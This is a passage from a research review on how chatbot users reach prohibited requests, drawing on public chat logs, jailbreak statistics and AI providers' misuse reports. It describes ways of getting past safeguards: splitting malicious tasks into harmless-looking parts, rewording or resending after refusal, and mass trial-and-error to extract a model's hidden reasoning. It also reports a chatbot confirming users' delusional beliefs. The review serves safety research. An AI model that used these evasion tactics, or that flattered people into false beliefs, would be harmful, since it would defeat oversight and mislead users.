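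The measures are also poorly suited to detecting escalation over several turns. Most describe one message at a time, and a gradual escalation can consist entirely of short, simple sentences. Two compare messages within a conversation by how much their words and subjects overlap, but an escalation in small steps should score much like any other conversation that stays on topic. The study is therefore not evidence that gradual escalation is either rare or common.

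In WildChat, the toxicity of users' text stayed roughly stable from month to month, while the toxicity of the replies dropped in June 2023 and stayed lower. This result depends less on the label. Creo and colleagues attribute the drop to model updates. If they are right, counts of prohibited output from early 2023 would overstate how much the same requests produced even a few months later.

### Counts of deliberate jailbreaking

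Researchers who looked for jailbreaks more directly found fewer. For *ToxicChat*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2023) collected 10,166 opening messages that users sent to a public demonstration of Vicuna over two weeks in spring 2023. Four researchers labelled the messages, after software had set aside those that were almost certainly harmless, and judged 7.10% toxic and 1.75% deliberate jailbreaks. OpenAI's classifier caught only 11.7% of the toxic messages, so the low rates it gives for other logs from that year are probably underestimates.

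Zeng and colleagues searched the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M for typical jailbreak phrases and found attempts in 0.43% of user messages, or 0.35% after correcting for false positives. The 6,403 matches contained only 2,199 different texts, which suggests that many users were pasting templates they had found elsewhere. Lin and colleagues' figure of 1.75% may be higher because human readers can recognise attempts that don't use the listed phrases. The difference could also come from the novelty of the Vicuna demonstration, or from one study counting only opening messages while the other counted all of them.

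*WildTeaming at Scale* (2024) looked more closely at how users try to get round restrictions. The researchers took conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat in which OpenAI's classifier had flagged the user's or the chatbot's messages. They ran the users' prompts on a model with light safety training and kept the roughly 16,850 that drew a harmful reply. They identified 35 tactics by hand in about 200 prompts, then used GPT-4 to search the rest for these and for new ones. GPT-4 found 105,438 instances, an average of about six per prompt, which the researchers grouped into 5,688 clusters.

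This is good evidence that ordinary users devise many kinds of jailbreaks without being asked to. But the search covered only single-turn conversations, so it could not have found gradual escalation, and the tactic's absence from the catalogue does not show how common it is. The number of prompts is also not an attempt rate, because the filtering removed attempts that failed on the test model and any in which the classifier flagged neither side of the conversation.

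The judge for *sharetrawl* did read whole conversations, and it labelled 1,173 of the 243,997 it scored (0.48%) as "jailbreak". If it recognised every jailbreak, those involving gradual escalation could make up at most about one in 200 of these shared conversations. But no human has checked the labels, and people may be more likely to share a successful jailbreak than a routine request. The published label also doesn't distinguish a jailbreak in the opening message from one that developed over several turns.

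## Do prohibited requests come at the start of a conversation or later?

Flagged messages mostly come at the start of a conversation. In the English part of LMSYS-Chat-1M, at least seven in ten of the conversations that set off either of two detectors did so with the opening message. This evidence comes from Zeng and colleagues, who calculated how the rate of flagged user messages changes from turn to turn across the 777,453 English conversations. The counts in the previous section don't separate early flags from late ones, because Zheng and colleagues, who released the log, marked a conversation as unsafe if OpenAI's classifier flagged any message in it.

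### What the two detectors found

The first detector is a lexicon, a list of search patterns for hostility and pressure aimed at the chatbot. It has eight categories in three families. The affective family covers profanity, insults, threats and hatred of social groups. The coercive family covers attempts to override the model's restrictions, aggressive demands and false claims of authority. The third family covers only pressure for sexual content. In messages longer than 800 characters, most patterns count only near the beginning or end, so a pasted chapter full of swearing is less likely to register as abuse.

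The second detector is the OpenAI moderation labels that came with the log. These mark toxic content whether the user is attacking the chatbot, asking it for a story or describing someone else. The two detectors mostly flag different messages. OpenAI's classifier flagged only 12,258 of the 31,755 messages that matched the lexicon.

| Share of user messages flagged | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
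| Lexicon, all categories | 2.43% | 1.61% | – |
| OpenAI labels, harassment and hate only | 1.44% | 0.50% | – |
| Lexicon, coercive family | 1.14% | 0.53% | 0.74% |
| Lexicon, affective family | 0.84% | about 0.77% | 1.25% |

The detected rate of coercive messages halves from the first turn to the second, then recovers only part of that loss. The rate of insults and threats dips slightly at the second turn but ends well above where it began. The second-turn affective rate is derived from the 63% rise that Zeng and colleagues report between the second and twelfth turns.

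The coercive rate includes aggressive demands as well as jailbreak attempts, so it is not a count of prohibited requests. Across the log, the patterns for aggressive demands matched slightly more messages (0.45%) than those for jailbreak attempts (0.43%). Some of the demand patterns match messages telling the chatbot to stop apologising or get to the point, which few people would say in an opening message. Some of the rate's recovery after the second turn may therefore reflect impatience with the answers rather than renewed attempts to get round the rules.

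For toxic content overall, the drop after the opening message is smaller. OpenAI's classifier flagged 4.03% of opening messages and 3.25% of later ones. About 70% of the flagged messages were flagged for sexual content, and a user who opens with an erotic story presumably continues it for several turns. Many of the later flags would then be for content that began in the first message.

### A limit on late onset

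Zeng and colleagues don't report how many conversations were first flagged after the opening turn, so below we use their rates to calculate limits on that number.

At least one detector fired in 6.82% of conversations. Subtracting the share with a flag on the opening message leaves the late onsets:

late onset = 6.82% − (4.03% + 2.43% − share of openings that both detectors flagged)

The last term is the only unknown. The table shows how much depends on it.

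| Assumption about openings that both detectors flagged | Flagged at the opening | Late onset, share of all conversations | Late onset, share of flagged conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| There were none | 6.46% | 0.36% | 5% |
| They were as common among lexicon matches as in the whole log | 5.52% | 1.30% | 19% |
| Every doubly flagged message in the log was an opening | 4.88% | 1.94% | 28% |
| Every opening that matched the lexicon was doubly flagged | 4.03% | 2.79% | 41% |

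The limit in the last row, which follows from the opening rates alone, can't be right because it would require about 18,900 openings flagged by both detectors, and the log has only 12,258 messages flagged by both at any turn. Late onset therefore occurred in between 0.36% and 1.94% of conversations. The lower figure is also unlikely because it assumes that the two detectors never agreed on an opening, even though they agree on over a third of lexicon matches. The second row is the most plausible guess, at 1.3% of conversations, or about a fifth of the flagged ones.

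Short conversations explain part of this front-loading. Only 236,767 of the conversations (30%) had a second turn, and the others could not have a late onset. Among conversations with at least two turns, between 1.2% and 6.4% had a late onset. On a service where people talk for longer, late onset could make up a larger share of flagged conversations even if users behaved the same way at each turn.

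By the same arithmetic, between a third and a half of all flagged messages came after the opening turn, but at most 41% of those were the first flagged message in their conversation. Treating all of these later messages as escalations would therefore greatly exaggerate how many conversations escalated.

Gradual escalation that these detectors can flag must be rarer than late onset, because late onset also includes many other cases. Examples are a false alarm late in a conversation and a user who swears at the chatbot on turn six over broken code. Late onset also includes a user who makes a politely worded prohibited request on turn one, is refused, and then pastes in a jailbreak, although this is persistence after refusal rather than gradual escalation.

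Prohibited requests that come late in a conversation can also follow a sudden change of request, though it is hard to say how many do. WildChat users often make new requests mid-conversation, as an earlier section described. But Schneider, Casanova Flores and Kranz (2024), in *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations*, read samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M and found several unrelated topics in fewer than 5% of conversations. If that is typical, changes of subject account for few of the late prohibited requests, although a user can also switch suddenly to a prohibited request on the same subject.

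The upper limit of 1.94% applies only to escalations in which neither detector flagged the opening and at least one flagged a later message. OpenAI's classifier could flag a love scene within the rules on turn one, and an escalation that started there would count as an early onset. An escalation in mild language throughout would not appear in any of these figures. The lower limit doesn't apply to gradual escalation, because every late onset could be an insult, an abrupt new request or a detector error. The log could therefore contain no visible gradual escalation.

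### What the rise over later turns can show

The rise in insults and threats may reflect which users stay in long conversations rather than users behaving worse as a conversation goes on. The rate at turn 12 covers only the conversations that lasted that long, and the people in them may have been different from the start. Suppose 1,000 people begin a conversation. Nine hundred are never hostile and leave after two turns, while the other hundred stay for twelve and each have a 10% chance of sending something hostile at every turn. The average rate would rise from 1% to 10% without any user becoming more hostile.

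To rule out the possibility that hostility rises only because calmer users leave, Zeng and colleagues followed the conversations that reached at least twelve user turns. In this fixed group, affective hostility rose from 0.53% at the second turn to 1.25% at the twelfth, so departures do not explain the increase. The rise was steeper than the one across all conversations, which began at about 0.77%. People who went on to have long conversations were less hostile than average at turn two, so the changing mix of users had hidden part of the increase.

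Even for a fixed group of conversations, the rate at each turn is an average, so it doesn't show whether individual users escalated. Out of 1,000 such conversations, about five would have a hostile message at turn two and twelve or thirteen at turn twelve. The first five users might have grown steadily ruder and be among the twelve, or they might have calmed down while a dozen others became hostile for the first time. The lexicon also counts a mild swear word and a threat as one match each, so a rising share of matches doesn't mean that anyone moved from mild to severe language.

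Hostile messages also seem to cluster in a minority of conversations. Zeng and colleagues found that the odds of a user's message matching the lexicon were 26.6 times as high if the user's previous message had matched, after controlling for features of the chatbot's reply and the position in the conversation. That would raise a 1% chance to about 21%. The later turns probably include some users who are repeatedly hostile and a much larger number who never are, so few users resemble the average curve.

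The fixed-group result concerns hostility toward the chatbot, not requests, and someone escalating toward a prohibited story has good reason to stay pleasant.

Schneider and colleagues came closer to following individual conversations. They compared each message's toxicity score with that of the message before and found that users made large jumps in toxicity much more often than the chatbot did. But they treated the score before the first message as zero, so every toxic opening counts as a large jump. The result therefore partly repeats the finding that toxic requests come early, and it is weaker evidence than it seems that sudden change is the usual pattern.

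They also read 500 conversations in which at least one message had a toxicity score of 0.25 or more, to find what had prompted the most toxic message in each. Users were the main source, usually because they had asked for toxic content outright. The researchers sorted the conversations by who prompted the toxicity and how strongly, so the results don't show how many escalated gradually. In one example that comes close, the user asks the chatbot to play a character, then on the next turn specifies an arrogant one who enjoys bullying. The two requests score 0.0 and 0.1, and the reply scores 0.6. The exchange is only two turns long, but it shows that mild messages can lead to a toxic reply without any of the user's messages being flagged.

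Schneider and colleagues also explain why user messages often become less toxic after the opening. Many users who met a refusal stopped there, so they contributed a toxic first turn and no second one. Others got what they wanted and followed up with something like "Tell me more", which asks for more of the same content without any toxic words for a classifier to recognise. Neither explanation requires users to have moderated their aims. These two effects must account for some of the drop at turn two, though nobody has measured how much.

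### Why the opening message?

Ready-made jailbreaks account for some of the early peak. In *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) found that many of the jailbreak prompts in their log were exact copies of ones circulating online. The seven most prominent appeared 9,845 times in total. The most frequent appeared 3,903 times but came from only 211 users, about 18 times each. For five of the seven, a classifier flagged more than 60% of the chatbot's replies as toxic, which Zhao and colleagues treated as success. A user who has a prompt that usually works can send it as the first message.

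Pasted prompts don't appear to explain the whole early peak, however. Schneider and colleagues removed conversations whose opening message appeared more than three times or followed a common template, which cut the English log from 777,000 conversations to 295,000. Toxicity was still often high at the start of the remaining conversations. The results are shown in charts without a rate for each turn, so it isn't possible to say how much of the peak was left.

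Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, extracted 275,635 story requests from the enlarged WildChat log and looked for successive versions of the same prompt. They linked each version to the most similar earlier one, which produced 24,291 "edit trees", each starting from a single original prompt. In 83.1% of the trees that contained a jailbreak, the original prompt already included one. The researchers conclude that jailbreaking is typically an up-front strategy and not a reaction to refusal.

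That conclusion fits the LMSYS data, with two reservations. The root of a tree is the earliest version of a prompt, but a user could have chatted for several turns before sending it. The method is also better at capturing people who paste and edit long prompts, because Deshmukh and colleagues dropped everything under 20 words and did not study requests to revise a story within the chat. Gradual escalation often consists of such requests, so a novelist who asks for each scene to be slightly franker than the last would barely show up in the edit trees.

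The kind of user a model attracts also affects when flags occur. Zeng and colleagues found that harassment flags ranged from 0.20% to 7.03% of opening messages across 24 models, but only from 0.34% to 2.26% of messages on later turns. Llama-2-7B-chat had the lowest opening rate, and because no model's later rate was below 0.34%, its harassment flags were more common after the first turn than on it. Its opening rate is based on only six messages. Still, the result suggests that the early peak comes from visitors who arrive intending to test or misuse a model, and that a service with fewer such visitors might not have an early peak.

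Most of this evidence is also old. The LMSYS conversations and the pasted prompts that Zhao and colleagues counted date from 2023 and early 2024, when a widely shared prompt could work for months. Developers have since made some models much more resistant to reusable jailbreaks, as FAR.AI's tests in an earlier section show. The older logs can't show whether users now respond to a failed pasted prompt by escalating gradually, switching to a more permissive model or giving up.

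### What users do after a refusal

Zeng and colleagues paired each chatbot reply with the user's next message, for a total of 721,020 pairs. The odds that the next message matched the lexicon were 1.97 times as high after a refusal as after other replies, with a 95% interval from 1.85 to 2.10. This estimate controls for the reply's length, whether it contained an apology or hedging, the position in the conversation, and the conversation's total length. Also controlling for whether the user's previous message matched the lexicon lowers the estimate to 1.72. With OpenAI's harassment flags as the outcome, the two estimates are 1.84 and 1.60.

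Lexicon matches would still be rare after a refusal, even with odds 1.97 times as high as after an ordinary reply. If the chance of a match after an ordinary reply is 1.7%, which is about the average for later turns, the chance after a refusal would be roughly 3.3%.

The raised odds also don't show that users repeated the request the chatbot had refused. The lexicon counts insults, demands to stop apologising and new jailbreak attempts alike as matches, but misses polite rewordings of the refused request. The patterns used to identify refusals also catch statements of inability, such as a chatbot saying it has no access to some information. And chatbots refuse most often when users ask for something objectionable, so those users may have been more likely to send a flagged message next even without a refusal. Controlling for earlier matches only partly addresses this, since a request can lead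 to a refusal without matching the lexicon.

Frustration with unhelpful answers to ordinary questions evidently explains at least some of the pattern. Hostility was also more likely after an apology, with odds 1.56 times as high under the same kind of controls. The link remained when Zeng and colleagues left out refusals, and again when they left out every conversation with a jailbreak attempt.

Deshmukh and colleagues come closest to directly measuring persistence. They used a classifier to detect refusals and found that the models declined about 23% of explicit story prompts and 1.9% of the others. Among sensitive prompts, 17% of those that followed a refusal repeated the same text within two hours, compared with 8% of those that followed any other reply.

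The second figure is a baseline for the first. People resend story prompts that have already worked because they want another version, so a refusal seems to add about nine percentage points to the rate of resending. The 17% is also a share of follow-up prompts, not of refusals. Users who gave up after a refusal sent no follow-up, so fewer than 17% of refusals led to an identical resend. But the measure ignores rewordings, which could easily outnumber exact copies.

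Deshmukh and colleagues also tested whether repeated refusals explain why users revise explicit stories so much. Among users who wrote both explicit and non-explicit stories, edit trees with explicit prompts were 1.78 times as large as those without. In trees with no refusals, they were still 1.54 times as large. Most of the extra effort therefore seems to come from sustained interest in the material rather than from trying to overcome refusals. A long run of similar explicit requests can look like an attempt to get past refusals even when the chatbot has been complying.

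Users often repeat or revise requests even when nothing sensitive is involved. In WildChat, according to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, 26.51% of user messages retried an earlier request with feedback or clarification, and another 4.77% repeated it without adding anything. Together, these made up 43% of user messages after the opening one. After the fifth turn, retries with feedback or clarification made up 83.15% of messages, so a typical long conversation is mostly a user trying to get a better version of the same thing.

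*Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) describes a smaller sample that one author labelled by hand. It contained 223 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M, left from an initial 300 after offensive and non-English ones were removed. Users gave feedback on the chatbot's answers 101 times, including 37 times by repeating or rephrasing their request. Persistent attackers do this too, but these users had harmless aims, as far as the text shows.

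A refusal can give users a reason to try again. Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed nearly 50,000 single-turn comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose the better of two replies. Refusals on ethical grounds won 8% of the time, while ordinary answers won 36%. Refusals did better when the request was clearly sensitive, so the most dissatisfied users may be those who asked for something fairly innocent. The data don't show whether anyone tried again after voting.

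How an honest user responds to a refusal greatly affects how much help they get. In *Useless but Safe?*, Zheng and colleagues simulated users who explained their harmless purpose and users who only reworded the question, disputed the refusal or made small talk. When users explained, the chatbot supplied 24 to 51 percentage points more of the information they needed, depending on the model. When they didn't, the gain was 5 to 20 points. Many real users probably just rephrase the question.

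Starting a new chat may work better than repeating the same request or arguing in the old one. Deshmukh and colleagues report that identical resends got past the refusal about 36% of the time for the average user. Among people who had tried both ways, the success rate was 28% in a new conversation and 7% in the same one, presumably because a model tends to repeat a refusal that is already in the conversation. In their edit trees, 94.2% of revised prompts had their closest earlier version in a different conversation. That share would be lower if they had included short follow-ups within a chat, but it shows that users do much of their revising and retrying across conversations. A turn-by-turn analysis like Zeng and colleagues' would record each of these new attempts as another opening message.

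## What do providers' misuse reports show about how offenders proceed?

Public logs contain little evidence about serious offenders, but providers publish case studies of people they have banned. Four reports from Anthropic and OpenAI contain 53 such cases, excluding attempts to copy a model. None of the 53 describes a user who escalated gradually within one conversation. In about half, the user made the aim plain to the chatbot or had an explicit request refused. Several users who were refused then asked for something milder, or for a harmless-looking part of what they wanted. These cases don't establish that gradual escalation is rare among offenders, because the companies pick unusual cases and often leave out how users made their requests.

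### From detection to publication

An investigation usually starts with an automated detection. One of the biology cases in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) began when a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. Other investigations start with a tip. Researchers who track the Wagner Group, a Russian mercenary organisation, alerted Anthropic to an influence operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI alerted it to one in Kenya. Investigators then look for linked accounts, try to identify who is behind them, ban the accounts and share their findings with other companies or the authorities. After that, the company decides which cases to publish.

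Anthropic says its published cases, from December 2025 to August 2026, "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Because Anthropic chose them for novelty, they can't be used to estimate how often users escalate gradually. If gradual escalation were routine, the company might leave it out for that reason.

The method of detection also affects which offenders appear in the reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) explains that much threat activity falls into a "gray zone" of requests that could be innocent or abusive, such as translating a text, modifying code or creating a website. The company therefore looks for patterns of behaviour instead of judging single exchanges. This probably makes an operation with dozens of accounts easier to find than one person who persuades a chatbot to comply over ten turns. The resulting case studies describe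 operations and rarely follow a conversation turn by turn.

Some of OpenAI's more recent publications report on single operations, such as *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026). TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* covers another case from August 2026, and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026) covers a report from October.

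### How the offenders asked

The table sorts the 53 cases by what the provider says about the user's approach. A case can appear in more than one row. The last two columns refer to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026).

| Approach | Anthropic, Sept 2026 (37 cases) | OpenAI, Oct 2025 (7) | OpenAI, Feb 2026 (7) | OpenAI, June 2026 (2) |
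|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made the aim plain, or had an explicit request refused | 17 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Gave a false or misleading account of the work | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Split the task into harmless-looking parts | 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Persisted after a refusal | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Escalated gradually within one conversation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Not stated | 11 | 5 | 2 | 0 |

Sorting some of these cases took judgement. Anthropic describes some cases as a group, saying for instance that the users in four weapons cases split their work across many sessions, and the table applies such statements to every case in the group. A user who came back after a refusal with a milder request for the same project counts as persisting, while a switch to harmless-looking parts counts only as splitting. Where a provider describes only what the user produced, as in all six of Anthropic's main hacking cases, the approach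 counts as not stated. Another reader might move a few cases between the first row and the last, but the row of zeros would stay the same.

Those zeros are weak evidence that gradual escalation is rare. Even if the 53 cases were a random sample of offenders and providers always mentioned gradual escalation when it occurred, finding none would be compatible with a true share of up to about 5.5% at the 95% confidence level. Neither assumption is true, so the real share could be higher.

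Many offenders were open about who they were or what they were doing. OpenAI found that a user in a romance scam run from Cambodia had asked for tax advice and given their occupation as "scammer". Iranian propagandists hid their location from Anthropic with foreign phone numbers and rerouted connections, but named their institutions and roles in conversation with Claude. A user working for officials of the United Arab Emirates gave Claude standing instructions that described a coordinated operation to dismantle the Muslim Brotherhood. Several Chinese surveillance operators told Claude to act as an analyst serving the state.

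This openness resembles the pattern in the public logs, where most flagged conversations are flagged from the first message, but open offenders are also easier to catch. Similarly, Anthropic regards overt malicious intent in biology as a sign that a user is not very sophisticated, and says that more capable users can get help through exchanges that look beneficial. The first row of the table is therefore probably too large compared with the rows below it.

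Users who misled the chatbot did so in different ways. One person in China, working on a system to intercept torpedoes, claimed to represent a manufacturer in the US defence sector. A Chinese app studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps that it advertised as fully human. Its instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary companion or role-play service, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the charges behind it. In two weeks, the personas talked to at least 25,000 people and Claude handled about 2.36 million messages.

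The studio didn't need to escalate because its deception was built into the service before the first message. With that many messages, it could also dominate a provider's count of violations, much as heavy users dominate the fiction in WildChat.

A false identity may be meant to deceive people other than the chatbot. In one of OpenAI's February cases, users apparently based in China wrote emails to American officials and policy analysts in the name of a consulting firm that OpenAI considers a false front. They clearly meant to mislead the recipients. OpenAI doesn't say whether ChatGPT would have refused if they had told it the truth, so the approach counts as "not stated".

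### Harmless parts of a harmful whole

The clearest account of task splitting is OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025), which also appears in the October 2025 report. OpenAI banned several ChatGPT accounts that it believes belonged to one Russian-speaking operator. It linked the accounts to criminal groups because it saw evidence of the work posted in a Telegram channel for those groups. The operator wanted to develop malware, including tools to control other people's computers, steal their passwords and avoid detection.

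ChatGPT refused plainly malicious requests. The operator typically asked instead for pieces of code that were not harmful in themselves, and OpenAI thinks the operator probably assembled these into malware elsewhere. Many requests required deep knowledge of Windows and repeated debugging. Others were routine, such as generating passwords in bulk or automating job applications. The operator returned to the same code across many conversations, which OpenAI takes as a sign of continuing development rather than occasional testing.

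OpenAI found no evidence that ChatGPT had given the operator capabilities unavailable from public sources, and it couldn't verify what happened outside its service. It presents the splitting as a response to the refusals, but programmers normally build software from components, so this operator might have worked in much the same way with a chatbot that refused nothing.

The prohibited step was the assembly, which took place outside ChatGPT. Many of these conversations could have stayed at level 1 or 2 throughout on the five-level scale that Miah and colleagues use.

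Anthropic describes a similar case, in which an Iranian developer used free accounts to build malware and fake login pages aimed at people in Iran. The developer divided the projects into web-development requests that each looked benign. Claude refused roughly nine out of ten of the developer's openly malicious requests. Its safeguards were less effective when the developer broke up the work and continued it in later, smaller sessions, but Anthropic gives no figure for those. The refusal rate comes from one developer's direct requests and can't be generalized to other offenders.

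The most serious example is a group in northern Yemen that used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets and missiles. Its members hid what the software was for and spread the work over several sessions so that no single session would reveal the whole plan. They ran several copies of Claude at once, one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, and within hours the group asked Claude to help find out why.

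Other cases look like task splitting but may not be. In one of OpenAI's October cases, users worked in Korean through a cluster of accounts, each of which seemed to focus on one kind of task. A Russian procurement manager sent Claude requests for quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, each of which Anthropic calls mundane on its own. Neither provider says that the users divided the work to get past a refusal. A large office would divide it in much the same way, so the table doesn't count these cases as splitting.

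The case closest to gradual escalation in the four reports is another from October, which OpenAI calls "Phish and Scripts". Chinese-speaking users asked ChatGPT for help with deceptive emails and with code for routine tasks. OpenAI says that across multiple sessions they "pushed toward" simple prototypes of a system for controlling infected computers.

That describes a build-up, but one spread over several conversations, and OpenAI doesn't give the order of the requests or say which ones ChatGPT refused. It may not have been escalation, since work on harmless software also moves from small pieces to a working prototype. If it was escalation, it was planned, because OpenAI links the accounts to groups whose attacks security companies were already tracking.

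### What the offenders did after a refusal

Some of the clearest sequences in these reports go from a prohibited request to a milder one, the reverse of escalation. In mid-October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign. OpenAI concludes that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help in planning it.

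In the Central African case, Claude refused to help name real people as militants, which would have exposed them to action by the security forces. The user then switched to claims from anonymous sources. The same user had Claude score a radio station's staff partly on political loyalty. When Claude objected to the political criteria, the user gave the criteria neutral names and kept the scoring. A Turkish company building an election-manipulation platform for Malaysia also responded to refusals by negotiating more innocuous wording, which Anthropic says it did to keep working towards the same capability.

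These users persisted with the project more than with the exact request. The later messages might seem harmless on their own, since polishing a report or scoring staff is ordinary office work. A reader needs to see the refused request to understand the milder one, and in the Japanese case the two were about two weeks apart.

In one case, a user connected to the Chinese police asked Claude for a weekly report on people the authorities wanted to suppress, and Claude refused. After further prompting, it produced guidance that named ten private citizens and sorted them into categories for interception, questioning or close monitoring. Anthropic doesn't say how the later prompts differed, how many there were or whether they came in the same conversation, so the user might have repeated the request, disguised it or approached it in steps. The case counts as persistence either way, because the first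 request was already prohibited.

Some users dealt with safeguards by using other models, including those of other companies, where the provider could not follow them. The developers of a research platform used by virologists, some with military connections, built in a fallback that sent a competitor's model the prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic's records of such a prompt would show a refusal with no follow-up, much like those of a user who gave up. A researcher planning experiments on bird flu used only Anthropic's weaker models, which had less strict safeguards. Zhipu, a Chinese AI developer, wanted answers about hacking to train its own model. After Claude Fable's safeguards foiled the attempt, Zhipu switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

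The campaigns left out of the table, including Zhipu's, are cases of what Anthropic calls illicit distillation, in which a company secretly collects a model's answers on a large scale to train its own. In another of these campaigns, a well-funded company used trial and error, sending Claude more than 12,000 requests that each tried a different technique to extract its hidden reasoning. Claude rejected the vast majority, and the company used the few techniques that worked in a larger campaign.

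This fits what Jain and colleagues found in the laboratory, where attackers gained more from learning between attempts than from a long shared conversation. The situations differ because the company wanted Claude's reasoning rather than, for example, instructions for a crime. But the company's case shows that a determined user can search for a weakness through thousands of separate requests.

Several accounts of misuse end at the refusal. In one of OpenAI's June cases, ChatGPT declined to write personal attacks on a Chinese dissident. In the other, a user asked it to design a system to monitor "key persons" on social media and received about 500 words of general advice on storing data. OpenAI doesn't say whether either user asked again. This omission matters because a partial answer like the second would be a natural starting point for more specific questions.

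### A study of 832 banned accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, a much larger group than in any of the threat reports. They chose accounts with enough detail to match the users' actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques, so this sample is not random either. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), these were a subset of the accounts it banned in that period.

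Anthropic summarized the observed activity of each account, and the researchers extracted 13,873 observations of 482 techniques from these summaries. The most common activity was developing malware, with 560 accounts. Only 54 accounts used Claude to move between computers in a network they had broken into. The published results show what users asked for help with, but not the order in which they asked or how Claude responded.

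About 80% of the accounts misused Claude Code, a tool that lets Claude write and run software on a user's behalf. Users can give it a long task to carry out in many steps, so their sessions may look little like a chat. Even a full record of how these users proceeded might not show how people use an ordinary chatbot.

Guru and colleagues gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, and the share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The study scored each account only once, so the rise is a difference between two groups of accounts and doesn't show whether individual users' requests became more dangerous over time.

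The overall risk level of banned accounts can rise even if no individual user escalates. Suppose Anthropic banned 100 accounts in the spring, of which 33 were medium risk or higher, and another 100 in the autumn, of which 56 were. Each of the 200 users might still have asked for the same kind of thing from the first message to the last.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may also explain part of the rise. They think behavior changed too, because users increasingly sought help with work inside networks they had already entered. Help with identifying the accounts on a compromised system became 8.9% more common between the two periods, while phishing became 8.6% less common. Those figures concern the stages of a cyberattack rather than the order of requests in a conversation. A user could ask for help with a late stage in the first message, and the most dangerous request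 need not come last.

The scoring method adds together a user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible impact. Because it adds these rather than multiplying them, a user with no malicious intent can still score above zero. Guru and colleagues want the method to identify cases such as an inexperienced person who experiments with a coding tool and inadvertently produces a working exploit. If the person reached that point gradually, this would be unplanned drift. They don't say whether any of the 832 accounts fitted the description.

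### Counts without a path or a total

These reports don't show directly how often users escalate gradually, because none gives the number of conversations that reached a prohibited request by each route, out of a known total. OpenAI disrupted and reported more than 40 networks between February 2024 and October 2025, but a network can be a handful of accounts or a whole scam centre. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts in biology, most of them ordinary civilian science. It doesn't say how many conversations it searched or how the worrying ones developed.

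OpenAI's figures on scams suggest how much misuse the published cases may leave out. In October 2025, it said that people were using ChatGPT to identify scams millions of times a month, up to three times more often than they used it to carry out scams. If both figures count the same kind of use, scammers used ChatGPT at least several hundred thousand times a month. OpenAI says that most of the interactions it saw from scammers were simple tasks such as translation. A scammer can paste in a message to be translated and has little reason to work up to the request gradually.

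## How often do long conversations drift toward harm without a plan?

Nobody has published a count of conversations in which a user who started with no prohibited goal gradually came to make a prohibited request. The closest figure from real traffic is Anthropic's finding that fewer than one Claude conversation in a thousand had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. Most conversations with this kind of problem seem to have got worse as they went on. But a user can become convinced of a conspiracy without asking for anything that a policy forbids, so this figure doesn't measure how often users drift toward prohibited requests.

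The people in this section mostly came to a chatbot for company, a story, advice or help with work. When such a conversation drifts toward harm, the user's messages, the chatbot's replies or both may be escalating, and a single score for the whole conversation doesn't show which.

### A rate from ordinary Claude conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude models to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. They rated potential rather than actual harm because a transcript seldom shows what a user went on to believe or do. Severe potential for "reality distortion", where Claude confirms delusional beliefs or supplies invented information, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief appeared in 0.048%.

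In most of the reality-distortion cases, the problem grew during the conversation, for example because the user's theory expanded to include more people and events. Cases in which users relied on Claude to make moral judgements or personal decisions for them mostly stayed at the same level, as users kept returning with similar questions.

If more than half of the severe reality-distortion cases escalated, the escalating cases made up between 0.038% and 0.076% of all conversations, or roughly four to eight in 10,000. This estimate is loose because a Claude model judged the direction from summaries of groups of similar conversations, not from each conversation. The 7,200 conversations behind those summaries also included moderate cases, which may develop differently from severe ones. At least five in six must have been moderate, since severe cases numbered about 1,140 (0.076% of 1.5 million).

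Typically, users looked for confirmation of something they already suspected, Claude gave it, and they built on the answer. Claude seldom invented the false belief. An initial screening removed conversations with malicious intent, so as far as the researchers could tell, these users were not asking for prohibited material.

User complaints would be a poor way to find such conversations. Among conversations that users rated, those with moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average. Their share of rated conversations also appeared to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know whether this was because of changes in Claude, its users or the kind of user who leaves feedback.

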